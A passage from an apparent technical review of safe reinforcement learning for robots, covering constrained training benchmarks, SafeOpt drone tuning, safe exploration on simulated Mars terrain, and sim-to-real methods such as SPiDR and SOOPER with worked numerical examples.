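In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and enlarged the benchmark, adding more robots, camera input and tasks for several agents at once. They tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments. In one new task, a pair of robot hands throws and catches a ball. A finger joint that can turn 20 degrees either way incurs a cost whenever it turns more than 10, a limit a designer might set to protect a delicate mechanism.

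Constraints worked well in tasks where the only rule was a speed limit. In these tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less cost than PPO and 45% less reward. Navigation among randomly placed obstacles remained difficult. By the published averages, PPO-Lagrangian kept within budget in 14 of the 20 navigation tasks and CPO in 8. With PPO-Lagrangian, Doggo earned only 1% to 9% of PPO's reward when it had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box.

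Ji and colleagues also found that PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung further above and below the limit during training than CPO's did. A PID controller, a standard engineering device, reduces these swings by setting the penalty weight according to the current excess, how fast it is changing, and how much has built up over time. In their tests, the version with this controller spent less of its training far above the limit.

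All of this took place in simulation. Ji and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to complex real-world applications, and that their constraints leave out many of the considerations that matter when robots work with people.

### Constrained training for general-purpose robots

Several of the people behind Safety-Gymnasium later applied the same mathematics to vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *SafeVLA* (2025) treats fine-tuning a VLA as a CMDP and, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), gives each kind of safety cost its own budget.

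The designers first specify what counts as unsafe, then provoke a wide range of unsafe behaviour, train the model under the constraints, and test it. They provoke unsafe behaviour because, in constrained training, the penalty weight on violations would stay at zero if the robot never did anything unsafe.

SafeVLA's robot is a simulated mobile manipulator that finds and fetches objects indoors. Its hazards include corners, blind spots, fragile objects and dangerous equipment. Papernotes' summary of *SafeVLA* reports an 83.58% reduction in the cost of violations and a 3.85% improvement in task performance. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026), which tests SafeVLA against its own method, reports that the reduction depended heavily on the task. Compared with fine-tuning without constraints, SafeVLA lowered cost by 86% when the robot only had to navigate, but by 36% when it also had to fetch something.

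Another 2026 system lets violations happen inside a world model, a learned predictor of what the robot will observe after a given action. *SafeDojo* (2026) criticises earlier constrained methods for unsafe exploration and trains a VLA on safety costs that it predicts from generated video. According to Wizwand, a site that collects research abstracts, it balances these costs against task success with a Lagrangian method. The robot can drop a glass in the generated video without breaking a real one. What it learns depends on whether the video model predicts the fall accurately and whether the cost predictor assigns it a cost.

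### Whether harm should have a budget

Like the café robot, a robot trained under a budget of violations usually does best by using all of it. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) object that an expected total of violations spreads the danger of one moment over a whole journey, even though a car can collide in a single step.

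Ray and colleagues argue that a budget is better than a single reward, because under a single reward enough success at the task can justify any amount of harm. They add that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which reducing violations further no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. This is reasonable for brushing against a vase, but less convincing for their own opening example, in which a robot should never injure a person while exploring.

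Setting d = 0 in a Lagrangian method doesn't solve the problem. The Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for violations, is then updated to multiplier + step size × J_c. Since J_c is never negative, the multiplier can rise but never fall. A robot that commits many violations early in training would be left with a high multiplier for good, and the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to stand still, as Doggo more or less did.

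Tayal and Nambi replace the running total with a judgment about each state. Their method, ShieldVLA, trains a safety critic to estimate the smallest safety margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. If a robot is going to pass three obstacles with margins of 30, 10 and −5 centimetres, where a negative margin is a violation, the critic should output roughly −5, however large the other two are. Training increases only the reward in states that the critic rates as safe and only safety in all others, so no reward can compensate for danger in those states.

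The critic learns from scores that a separate vision-language model gives each camera image. For a simple simulated car and a small wheeled robot, for example, the model rates how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading for it or touching it, how much of it is hidden, and how much room there is to manoeuvre. People wrote these questions and chose their weights. They also had to label each episode according to whether anything unsafe happened.

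Tayal and Nambi tested the result in five simulated environments. The table shows the average cost per episode, then the percentage of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without a violation.

| Task | No constraints | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | 45.7 / 8% | 2.66 / 22% | 1.3 / 32% |
| Wheeled robot | 22.2 / 30% | 14.6 / 34% | 6.90 / 54% |
| Indoor navigation | 13.2 / 45% | 1.82 / 59% | 1.44 / 68% |
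| Indoor fetching | 14.1 / 15% | 8.98 / 34% | 5.50 / 49% |
| Robot arm | 45.0 / 10% | 13.4 / 34% | 3.50 / 45% |

ShieldVLA did better than SafeVLA in every case, though the average reduction in cost works out at about 47%, not the 57% that Tayal and Nambi report. It was also less affected when they changed the colours of the scene. On the wheeled robot, SafeVLA's cost rose from 14.6 to 22.6, and ShieldVLA's from 6.9 to 7.8. Even so, ShieldVLA failed to reach the goal without a violation in about a third of episodes at best and two-thirds at worst.

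Much of the improvement in safety may come from the critic rather than from dropping the penalty. When Tayal and Nambi used the same critic in a Lagrangian penalty on the wheeled robot, the cost rose only slightly, from 6.9 to 7.8, but clean successes fell from 54% to 33%. In this test, treating safety as a condition instead of a penalty mainly made the robot better at its task. ShieldVLA also still uses a form of budget, since it pushes harder towards safety in dangerous states whenever the average cost exceeds a set limit.

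*VLSA* (2025) takes the objection further, arguing that training alone always leaves safety dependent on a model's probabilistic outputs. It adds a layer that enforces explicit constraints on the robot's actions while it operates, so someone has to know those constraints and write them down.

Lin and colleagues instead train a separate emergency controller. They train it only to maximise the long-run chance of staying within a given set of safe states, assuming the task controller will choose the worst possible action. They tested it in a grid world and in a Safety-Gymnasium car task with a fixed layout, which is easier than the random layouts of the original benchmark.

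Under these stricter rules, the robot still has to learn which actions are dangerous. Lin and colleagues' controller has to estimate from experience how likely each action is to lead out of the safe set. ShieldVLA's critic needs enough examples from near the edge of the safe region, which Tayal and Nambi say are hard to get when unsafe events are very rare.

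## A quadrotor tuned by stepping outward from settings known to be safe

A robot can look for the edge of a safe region without crossing it by starting from settings known to be safe and moving outward in small steps. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, did this with a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, the same model that Gandhi and colleagues crashed 11,500 times. They made 30 test flights, and none fell below the performance level they had defined as safe. A later experiment with the same method ended in a serious crash because the researchers had defined safety badly.

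Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced the algorithm, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015) and tried it on film recommendations and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from a few trials to search for the best setting when many trials would be impractical. Each trial here is a whole flight with fixed settings, so the drone doesn't learn in mid-air.

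### Two gains and thirty flights

The researchers tuned two numbers, called gains, in the rule that sets the drone's forward tilt:

tilt = k₁ × (position − target) + k₂ × velocity

The first gain determines how hard the drone tilts towards its target, and the second how strongly it brakes. On each flight the drone had to move one metre and settle there, while overhead cameras tracked it for five seconds. The flight's score was lower the farther the drone was from the target, the faster it moved, and the more it tilted, rotated or used its controls.

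Berkenkamp and colleagues counted a pair of gains as unsafe if it scored significantly worse than the starting pair, which flew poorly but stably. They set the threshold below the starting score because a threshold exactly at that score would have stopped the algorithm from accepting any neighbouring pair. The threshold does not directly measure crashes, but they reasoned that an unstable drone scores much worse over a long enough flight, so a drone that stays above the threshold is probably stable.

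The search space contained 10,000 pairs of gains, including some that were certain to crash the drone. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with an unstable pair, because it first tries the settings whose predicted performance is most uncertain. SafeOpt tested 30 pairs on the drone, 0.3% of the total, and found gains that took it to the target quickly and smoothly.

### From one safe flight to a safe set

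The inference is easy to do by hand if there is a known limit on how fast safety can change. Suppose one setting has a measured safety of 5, anything below 2 is unsafe, and safety changes by at most 3 per unit of distance between settings. The margin is 5 − 2 = 3, and it takes at least 3 / 3 = 1 unit to use it up. Every setting within distance 1 is therefore safe, although nobody has tried any of them. In general, an untried setting a′ is safe if

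l(a) − L × distance(a, a′) ≥ h

for some tested setting a. Here l(a) is the lowest plausible safety of the tested setting, L is the limit on the rate of change (the Lipschitz constant), and h is the threshold. If the measurement of 5 could be wrong by 0.6, then l(a) is 4.4 and the safe distance shrinks to 0.8.

Each new trial extends the range known to be safe. Suppose measurements are exact and safety actually falls by 1.5 per unit, so that danger begins at distance 2. At distance 1, the robot measures 3.5, which shows that another 0.5 units are safe. At 1.5, it measures 2.75, which adds another 0.25. The steps keep halving as the robot approaches the danger, so it never gets there.

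SafeOpt adds a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from a few noisy measurements and attaches an error band to every prediction. The version that Berkenkamp and colleagues used on the drone works as follows:

1. Fly the setting already known to be safe and record its score.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to all scores so far. It gives each untried setting a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ, which is larger for settings further from those already flown.
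3. Calculate a pessimistic score, μ − 2σ, and an optimistic one, μ + 2σ.
4. Put every setting whose pessimistic score clears the threshold into the safe set.
5. Within the safe set, find the settings that could turn out to be the best, and those that would enlarge the set if they achieved their optimistic score.
6. Fly whichever of these has the widest error band, then go back to step 2.

With a threshold of 2, a setting with a predicted score of 4 and a σ of 0.5 is in the safe set, because its pessimistic score is 3. A setting with the same prediction and a σ of 1.2 is excluded, because its pessimistic score is 1.6. It may be safe, but there is too little evidence to try it. The method therefore identifies safe settings and leaves the rest unclassified. Unlike the crash-trained drone, this one has no examples of failure, so it can't distinguish a fatal setting from a mediocre one that it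 hasn't reached.

SafeOpt can also miss good settings. If the best gains lie beyond a band of dangerous ones, small safe steps will never reach them, and SafeOpt guarantees only the best setting it can reach safely from its starting point.

The original SafeOpt combined the error band with the smoothness limit L. For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped L, which they regarded as one more number to tune, and used only the error band. The journal version, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), covers the search with and without L. Its main theorem uses L to show that the search is safe and finds the best setting it can safely reach. A second proof shows that the search stays safe without L, but does not guarantee that it explores everything it could. The flights again used only the error band.

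Neither proof covers the actual flights. The proofs require a band wide enough to contain the true value for every setting on every flight at once. Berkenkamp and colleagues found such a band too cautious to be practical, so they used two standard deviations instead, which roughly limits the risk on each flight separately. A normally distributed value falls more than two standard deviations below its mean about 2.3% of the time. If all 30 flights had been at the very edge of the safe set, with independent errors, the chance of at least one falling below the threshold would have been about 50%. The real risk was lower because most flights were not at the edge, but 30 flights without a violation are only modest evidence that the method is safe.

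### A crash within the rules

The serious crash happened when Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a more sophisticated controller using a new score. This score measured only how far the drone was from where it should be, and left out tilt, rotation and control effort. They again used the score as the only test of safety.

A drone that corrects its position aggressively does well on such a score. One of the two settings, a time constant, determines how quickly the drone tries to correct an error, with lower values making it react faster. The time constant started at 0.9, and the algorithm eventually classified values as low as 0.3 as safe. Low values amplify measurement noise, which can make a drone crash, and the researchers stopped the experiment after the first serious crash.

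They then added a second safety limit, which barred the drone from rotating faster than 0.5 radians per second. With both limits in place, the search stopped before it broke either. The algorithm was the same in both experiments. People had to learn from a crash that rapid rotation was a sign of danger, and then choose a limit for it.

Berkenkamp and colleagues then used data from the corrected drone's slower flights to help find safe settings for faster ones. They started with circles flown at 1 metre per second and built into the Gaussian process the assumption that similar speeds give similar results. This let them raise the speed in steps, each time to the fastest at which the model predicted a safe setting. They reached 1.8 metres per second, where the drone needed gentler settings than at 1 metre per second.

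### A way back

Between flights, engineers can set the gains to any values in the safe set. But a robot exploring a landscape has to travel from each place to the next, and it may reach a spot that is safe to stand on but impossible to leave.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended SafeOpt to this case. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the robot enter a state only if the state's pessimistic safety estimate clears the threshold, the robot can get there through safe states, and it can get back to the states already known to be safe. The route back may take many moves, as long as every state along it is safe.

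Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover, using real height data for a 120-by-70-metre patch of Mars. The rover could move one metre at a time in four directions, and climbing a slope steeper than 30 degrees could damage it. They set the limit at 25 degrees, or a rise of about 47 centimetres per metre. The patch included a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover could enter but not leave.

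SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area the rover could safely reach and kept out of the crater. Without the return test, the rover soon got stuck. Without the safety test, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted a slope that was too steep. Random exploration also ended in an unsafe move. In an earlier Mars simulation, from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), a rover exploring without safety rules also promptly got stuck in a crater.

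The rover had to learn only the terrain's heights, because it started with a correct model of where each move would take it and a correct limit on slopes. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the Gaussian process to make exploration on this terrain both safe and useful.

Many hazards, unlike rocks and craters, move or change. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, point out that the safe area can then shrink around a robot until it has no safe move left. Their method plans for the worst case by keeping as many safe states available as possible. They tested it in simulation, partly on real lunar terrain data.

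A balancing robot can't wait in a safe spot, because it falls if it does nothing, so the policy itself has to bring it back to safety. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) defines the safe states as the policy's region of attraction. If the robot starts in this set of states and follows the policy, it stays in the set and always ends up at its goal.

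Engineers find such regions with a Lyapunov function v, which works like height in a bowl. It is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If the policy lowers v at every step from every state where v ≤ c, the robot stays within that region and eventually reaches the goal. When the dynamics are uncertain, the algorithm accepts a state only if even a pessimistic estimate of v at the next step is lower than its current value. It then tries informative actions inside the region, updates its model, improves the policy and calculates a larger region. If an experiment takes the robot near the edge, the current policy brings it back.

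The researchers tested this on a simulated pendulum balanced upright by a motor too weak to right it once it leaned too far. The initial model had the wrong mass and no friction, so the initial policy worked only for small angles. After 50 measurements the safe region was much larger, and the pendulum had never fallen. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) had earlier learned the safe region for a given control law, also without leaving it.

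This is hard to extend to complicated robots because the algorithm checks the condition on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, a pendulum described by angle and speed needs 10,000 checks. Describing the drone's forward motion alone takes four variables, which would require 100 million. Later work keeps the pessimism but uses neural-network models and policies prepared in a simulator.

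### Danger without warning

These methods depend on a safe starting point. Engineers supplied one for the drone, and they suggest that simulation or experience can often provide a controller that is safe but performs poorly. Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration "hopeless" without a safe starting location.

The methods also need measured safety to fall gradually as the robot approaches dangerous settings. In the earlier example, safety was 5, the threshold was 2 and the limit was 3 per unit. If safety stays at 5 up to distance 0.9 and then drops straight to −10, the calculation still certifies everything up to distance 1, so the robot may try 0.95 and fail. Extra caution can make this worse, because a trial at 0.8 measures 5 again and extends the certified range to 1.8.

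The error band has the same weakness. In a Gaussian process with fixed settings, the band's width depends on where the trials were, how noisy they are and how smooth the function is assumed to be, but not on their results. Several good results close to a sudden drop in performance therefore narrow the band on both sides of the drop.

If the drop takes place over 0.01 units instead of instantly, the correct limit is 15 / 0.01 = 1,500 per unit. With this limit, the robot can certify only 3 / 1,500 = 0.002 units from a measurement of 5, and it needs 500 trials to cover one unit of safe ground. For a true jump, no limit is large enough, so Turchetta and colleagues give a discontinuous safety measure as an example where nobody can ensure that a robot visits only safe states.

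Physical contact is often a cliff of this kind. The accelerometer on the Carnegie Mellon drone would have recorded no impact one centimetre from a wall and a large one at the wall. Distance to the wall shrinks gradually, and Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest the smallest distance to an obstacle during a trial as a possible safety measure. But a designer can use this measure only if they already know that walls are dangerous and have a sensor that detects them, and the sensor may miss glass. Similarly, a mug on a tilting tray doesn't move until friction can no longer hold it, so an engineer has to measure the tray's angle, rather than the mug's movement, to see the slide coming.

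### Where the smoothness limit comes from

Even if the score has no sudden drops, the method needs a sound assumption about how smoothly it changes. The drone's designers dropped L, but this only moved the assumption into the Gaussian process. They assumed that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could make a large difference to the score, and kept that assumption fixed throughout. Adjusting it to the incoming data would have been risky, because the resulting confidence band might no longer contain the true function.

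The proof of safety in the 2016 paper multiplies σ by

B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where s measures the noise, γ is the most that the trials so far could have revealed, δ is the accepted probability of failure, and B is an upper bound on the function's norm. The norm, in full the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm, is a measure of how irregular a function is by the standards of the chosen model. The drone used 2 in place of the whole expression, so a function that required B to be 2 or more would already have needed a wider band.

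*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) found no practical example of anyone deriving the bound B from realistic knowledge of a system. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) cites numerical experiments in which too small a bound led to significant safety violations. It concludes that SafeOpt-type algorithms can't currently be guaranteed safe in practice as long as they depend on such a bound.

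*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes going back to the smoothness limit L, which the drone's designers had discarded. Its method, LoSBO, decides what is safe from L and a limit on measurement error, as in the calculation by hand, without relying on the Gaussian process for safety. An engineer may have some idea of how quickly a machine's response can change, whereas no one has a similar idea of B. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that L is about as hard to estimate as B.

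The other approach is to estimate B during the trials. *PACSBO* (2024) does this because a guess that is too low permits unsafe trials and one that is too high makes the robot needlessly cautious. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* deliberately overestimates B from the data and proves that the resulting search is safe with high probability. These methods don't require B to be known in advance, but they still assume that the model can represent the function. They also estimate smoothness from data on the safe side of the boundary, which provides little evidence of a hazard that changes gradually there and abruptly beyond it.

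### Robots with the rules written in advance

Some designers avoid these problems by writing down both the constraints and the dynamics before training. A prominent example is ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold). Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain and improve the method in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

Suppose a robot arm must keep its mallet short of the 1-metre mark on an air-hockey table. The constraint is k = x − 1 ≤ 0, where x is the mallet's position in metres. ATACOM adds a slack variable μ, the distance left before the mark, so that k + μ = 0. At 0.98 metres, μ is 0.02. The controller allows only movements that keep this equation true, so μ must shrink as fast as the mallet advances. The rules for μ make it shrink more slowly as it gets smaller, so the mallet can approach the mark but stops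 before crossing it.

The original ATACOM slows movement away from a limit as well as toward it, so a robot that gets close has trouble leaving. The 2026 version calculates whether an action would bring the robot closer to each limit and intervenes only if it would. In simulated air hockey and drone flight, this made learning faster and usually reduced violations or left them about the same, except at the very start of training. Violations were close to zero with either version. In two of the tasks, a standard algorithm without constraints was still violating the limits when training ended.

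The guarantee requires a perfect model, and even the simulated robots didn't have one. The model of the large air-hockey arm left out its motor torques and low-level controller, which Magliano and colleagues give as a reason faster strokes may cause small violations. Still, in learning to hit a puck, these robots had almost nothing to discover about danger, because the designers had already specified where the table ended and how the arm would move.

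A variant called D-ATACOM learns the constraints from data instead, and the robot again violates them. It normally begins with a warm-up in which the robot moves without constraints. In one simulated air-hockey task, Magliano and colleagues made the robot safer by skipping this warm-up, learning the constraint directly and fixing the tolerance for errors in advance. A looser tolerance let the robot explore more and score more often while the constraint was still inaccurate, but also caused more violations.

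## A race car that starts from a simulator's cautious policy

The quadrotor's engineers could start from a single pair of gains that kept it flying safely. A robot that has to steer around obstacles needs a whole safe policy before it can explore, and designers usually train that policy in a simulator, where a crash wastes only computing time. Simulation is also faster. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy for 200 million simulated steps in under an hour on one graphics card. A physical robot taking 60 steps a second would need about 39 days to take that many.

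Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, started a small race car with a cautious policy from a simulator, then had it continue learning on a real track. The initial policy has to follow the safety rules on the real car despite the differences between the simulator and reality.

### Many simulators instead of one

Sadeghi and Levine prepared their drone for real corridors by varying the look of simulated ones. Domain randomisation can do the same with physics. The designer picks a range for each quantity that the simulator may have wrong, such as friction, mass or motor strength, and trains one policy on many simulators with values drawn from those ranges. With a budget for harm, the problem becomes:

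maximise the average of J_r(π) over the simulators, subject to the average of J_c(π) ≤ d

A policy can stay within its cost budget on average and still far exceed it in one simulator. If its cost is 0 in nine simulators and 40 in the tenth, its average cost is 4, which is within a budget of 5, but the real robot may resemble the tenth simulator.

A policy can also fail when every simulator is nearly right. In an example from As and colleagues, a robot chooses between two actions, either of which may lead to a state that brings both reward and cost. In every simulator, the first action leads there 55% of the time and the second 50%, and the budget allows up to 55%. Training picks the first action because it earns more. If the real chances are 60% and 55%, the robot exceeds its budget, but the second action would have kept it within the limit.

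Their method, SPiDR, adds a penalty to the constraint cost wherever the simulators disagree about what an action will do:

new cost = c(s, a) + λ v(s, a)

Here v is the variance of the predicted next state across a group of randomised simulators, summed over the numbers that describe the state, and λ sets how much this variance counts. Suppose four simulators predict that a hard turn will take a car 1.8, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.2 metres forward. The variance is 0.04, so λ = 10 adds 0.4 to the turn's cost. For a gentle turn they predict 1.98, 1.98, 2.02 and 2.02 metres, which adds only 0.004. Training discourages the hard turn even if none of the simulators predicts a collision.

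The penalty comes from a proof that the real robot's cost can exceed the average simulated cost by at most a multiple of the difference between simulated and real dynamics. Nobody can measure that difference without the real robot, so SPiDR instead uses how much the simulators differ from one another. This is valid only if the real robot behaves much like the simulators on average, which As and colleagues call a mild sim-to-real gap.

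The researchers tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms. On the Go1, a time step had a cost of 1 if any joint came too near the end of its range, because legs that swing too far can hit each other and bring the robot down. With domain randomisation alone, the policies for both robots met the constraint in simulation but violated it by a wide margin in reality. SPiDR's policies met it in both. On the car, caution also increased the reward, because the less cautious policies often overshot the target.

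The penalty was still needed with wider randomisation. As and colleagues trained policies in one simulator and tested them in another. They widened the range of the car's throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policies still broke the constraint. The training simulator left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, which the test simulator included, and varying the throttle setting could not reproduce them.

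Setting a stricter budget of zero in simulation did not keep the real car within its limit either, because the training algorithm never found a policy that satisfied the constraint.

Designers also have to choose λ. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value and lowering it on the real robot until the measured cost approaches the budget. If the first value is large enough, no trial breaks the constraint, but designers need some knowledge of how good the simulator is to pick that value.

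### A robot dog with a second policy for emergencies

Designers can also pair a fast policy with a recovery policy that takes over when danger approaches. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Agile But Safe* with a Go1 that runs at up to 3.1 metres per second. They trained every part of the system in simulation.

The researchers first trained the fast policy to reach a goal among obstacles. Then they ran it for 200,000 simulated episodes and trained a safety critic on the outcomes. The critic predicts whether the fast policy will reach the goal without a collision, based on the robot's speed, the goal's position and the distance to obstacles in 11 directions. If the critic predicts failure, the robot searches the velocities that the critic rates as safe for the one that brings it closest to the goal. The recovery policy then brings the robot to that velocity as quickly as it can.

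Collisions are sudden, which makes them hard for a critic to learn. He and colleagues made the signal more gradual by relabelling the last ten time steps before each simulated impact with values that rise evenly from −0.8 to 1. The robot collided in 5.7% of test episodes with this change, compared with 14.7% without it.

The table compares the full system with the fast policy alone and with a policy trained by PPO-Lagrangian, the adjustable-penalty method from Safety Gym. In each simulated test, the robot had to get past eight obstacles in a 5.5 by 4 metre area.

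| | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| With recovery policy | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

The recovery policy prevented about three-quarters of the collisions, but the share of episodes that reached the goal rose by less than two percentage points. The share that ran out of time rose by 14 points.

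On the real robot, the full system succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 runs at each of three sites. Most of the problems that He and colleagues describe came from things the simulator had left out. The robot sometimes trembled near walls, which it had never met in simulation, and sometimes hit its head on the ground while running, because real motors behave differently from simulated ones. Both problems stopped after they added more randomisation to the training. In a dim corridor, the robot ran into something that its vision system had missed. They also warn that fast-moving objects may hit the robot, since every obstacle in the critic's training stood still.

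These robots stopped learning when they left the simulator. Two years before *Agile But Safe*, a team at Google used a recovery policy to let a legged robot learn in the real world. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes how the engineers defined a set of states in which the robot was close to falling but could still recover, then adjusted this set on the real robot. When the robot entered one of these states, the recovery policy took over until a model of the robot's dynamics predicted that it could safely continue.

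The robot learned an energy-saving walk and a narrow "catwalk" without falling. It fell four times while learning to balance on two legs, although it had practised this in simulation first. Training penalised each use of the recovery policy, and the share of time that policy was in control dropped from 20% to nearly zero in the energy-saving task, but only from 82.5% to 67.5% in the balancing task.

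### When to hand over

Yang notes that the team tuned parts of the switching rule by trial and error. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) derive their switching rule from the budget. Their algorithm is SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL).

SOOPER starts with a cautious "prior policy" that comes from a simulator or old data and usually earns little reward. A second policy explores and improves as the robot learns. The robot also uses data from its own runs to train a world model, which is an ensemble of neural networks that each predict what will follow an action. Their predictions tend to differ more where the robot has less data, so SOOPER uses the spread to measure the model's uncertainty.

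Before each action, the robot calculates:

cost so far + γ^t × Q(s, a)

It takes the exploring policy's action only if the result is below the budget d; otherwise the prior policy acts. Here t is the number of steps since the start of the run, γ is the discount factor, and Q is a pessimistic estimate of the total cost from now on if the robot takes action a and then follows the prior policy. The estimate is pessimistic because it adds a penalty for model uncertainty at every predicted step.

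Suppose the budget is 5, γ is 0.9, and the robot's first action had a cost of 2. For the next action, t = 1. If the exploring policy proposes an action with an estimate of 3, the total is 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, and the robot goes ahead. With an estimate of 3.5, the total is 5.15, and it hands over.

An estimate of 3.5 could pass later in the run. At t = 10, γ^t is about 0.35, so a robot that had still used only 2 of its budget could accept any estimate below about 8.6. This fits a budget that limits a discounted total, in which later harm counts for less.

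The rule works because Q is calculated as if the prior policy takes over right after the action. Whenever the robot goes ahead, it keeps enough of its budget to hand over control at the next step. It can therefore enter places that the prior policy would avoid, as long as the prior policy can get it out again within the remaining budget. The simulated Mars rover needed a safe route back for the same reason.

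### Why imagined runs end at a handover

SOOPER trains the exploring policy inside the world model, where collisions do no damage. An imagined run ends as soon as the rule would trigger a handover on the real robot. The exploring policy then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would collect from that point.

Suppose a car takes a tight shortcut that triggers a handover. If it has earned 4 by then and the prior policy would earn 6 from there, the imagined run scores 10, ignoring discounting. Training would favour a slightly wider route that avoids a handover and earns 15. But if the wider route earned only 8, the car would score higher by taking the shortcut and letting the prior policy finish the run.

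Inside the world model, the exploring policy only has to maximise a reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train it, with no Lagrange multiplier to adjust. When Wendl and colleagues let imagined runs continue past a handover to the prior policy, the exploring policy could not learn that it had triggered one. In simulated tests, that version kept incurring high costs, while the version whose imagined runs ended at a handover needed the prior policy less and less.

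The exploring policy also earns a bonus where the networks disagree, so it seeks out actions with uncertain results. The handover rule counts the same disagreement as a cost. The bonus draws the robot towards the limit of what it can predict, and the rule stops it from going too far beyond. New data reduce the disagreement, which lowers the cost estimates and lets the robot go further on later runs. The drone's safe set of gains grew in much the same way, but here the robot is learning a whole policy.

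### What the theorems promise

According to the first theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget d in every episode of training. This bound holds only on average, so the cost of a single run may exceed d.

The second theorem limits the regret, which is the total reward the robot loses over all episodes by not using the best safe policy from the start. The regret grows no faster than Γ^(7/2) × √N, where N is the number of episodes and Γ is the most information the data could provide about the dynamics. If Γ barely grows, running a hundred times as many episodes raises the limit on regret only about tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per episode falls to about a tenth. The robot therefore approaches the best safe policy. Some earlier methods guaranteed a good final policy but didn't limit poor performance during learning.

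Both proofs assume that the true dynamics lie within the model's error band. Like SafeOpt's proof, they also need a bound B on how irregular the unknown function is, and B is just as hard to find in practice. The proofs use a statistical model from the same family as the drone's Gaussian process, while the practical version of SOOPER uses neural networks. The theorems explain why the design should work, but evidence that it works on a robot has to come from experiments.

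### Five training runs on a real car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that received new commands 60 times a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Motion-capture cameras tracked the car, and delays in the tracking and the controls made the task harder.

The cost function adds a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy whenever the car comes within a set distance of a tyre's centre. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so hitting a tyre twice as fast adds four times the cost. The Carnegie Mellon drone's training labels, by contrast, marked every impact as equally bad. Each step the car spends outside the arena also adds a cost of 1.

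The researchers trained a prior policy in a simulator and then let the car learn on the track, repeating the experiment with five random seeds. By the end, the car earned about twice the prior policy's reward, and its average cost met the constraint throughout learning. The car may still have touched a tyre, since the constraint allows some cost and an average over five seeds can hide one bad run.

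The researchers repeated the experiment with a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps, or roughly ten minutes of real driving. The car again improved while meeting the constraint, but the simulator-trained policy had driven the car during those recordings, so the second prior policy still depended indirectly on the simulator.

The prior policy also speeds up learning. In a simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with a method that used a hand-written emergency brake as its fallback. With the brake, the robot stayed within its budget but learned more slowly. When the exploring policy started from scratch instead of from a trained policy, it failed to learn the task within 200 episodes with either fallback.

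### Where the first safe policy comes from

The safety guarantee depends on the prior policy already meeting the constraint on the real robot. If it doesn't, handing over to it can't make the robot safe. Suppose the budget is 5 and the prior policy's true expected cost is 6. With an accurate estimate, the robot would hand over before its first step, but the expected cost would still be 6. If the estimate were too low, say 4, the robot would also explore as if it had 1 left in its budget, when the prior policy alone already exceeds it.

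The evidence that the prior policy is safe has to come from outside SOOPER. In most of the simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy with SPiDR, whose proof assumes that reality is close to the simulators. Training it on old data has the same problem, because something had to control the robot while it collected the data. In practice, engineers find out whether the first policy is safe by running it. A mistake does little damage with a small car and three tyres, but with a full-sized car near people, the first run could be the most dangerous part of the experiment.

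Designers who doubt their simulator can start with a more cautious policy. In another simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues began with three prior policies that differed in caution and performance. With all three, the robot met the constraint and earned close to the best possible reward by the end, so the extra caution lowered its reward mainly at the start. SOOPER also stayed within its budget when the researchers disturbed each action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the prior policies had trained without this disturbance.

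### Safety in every plausible model

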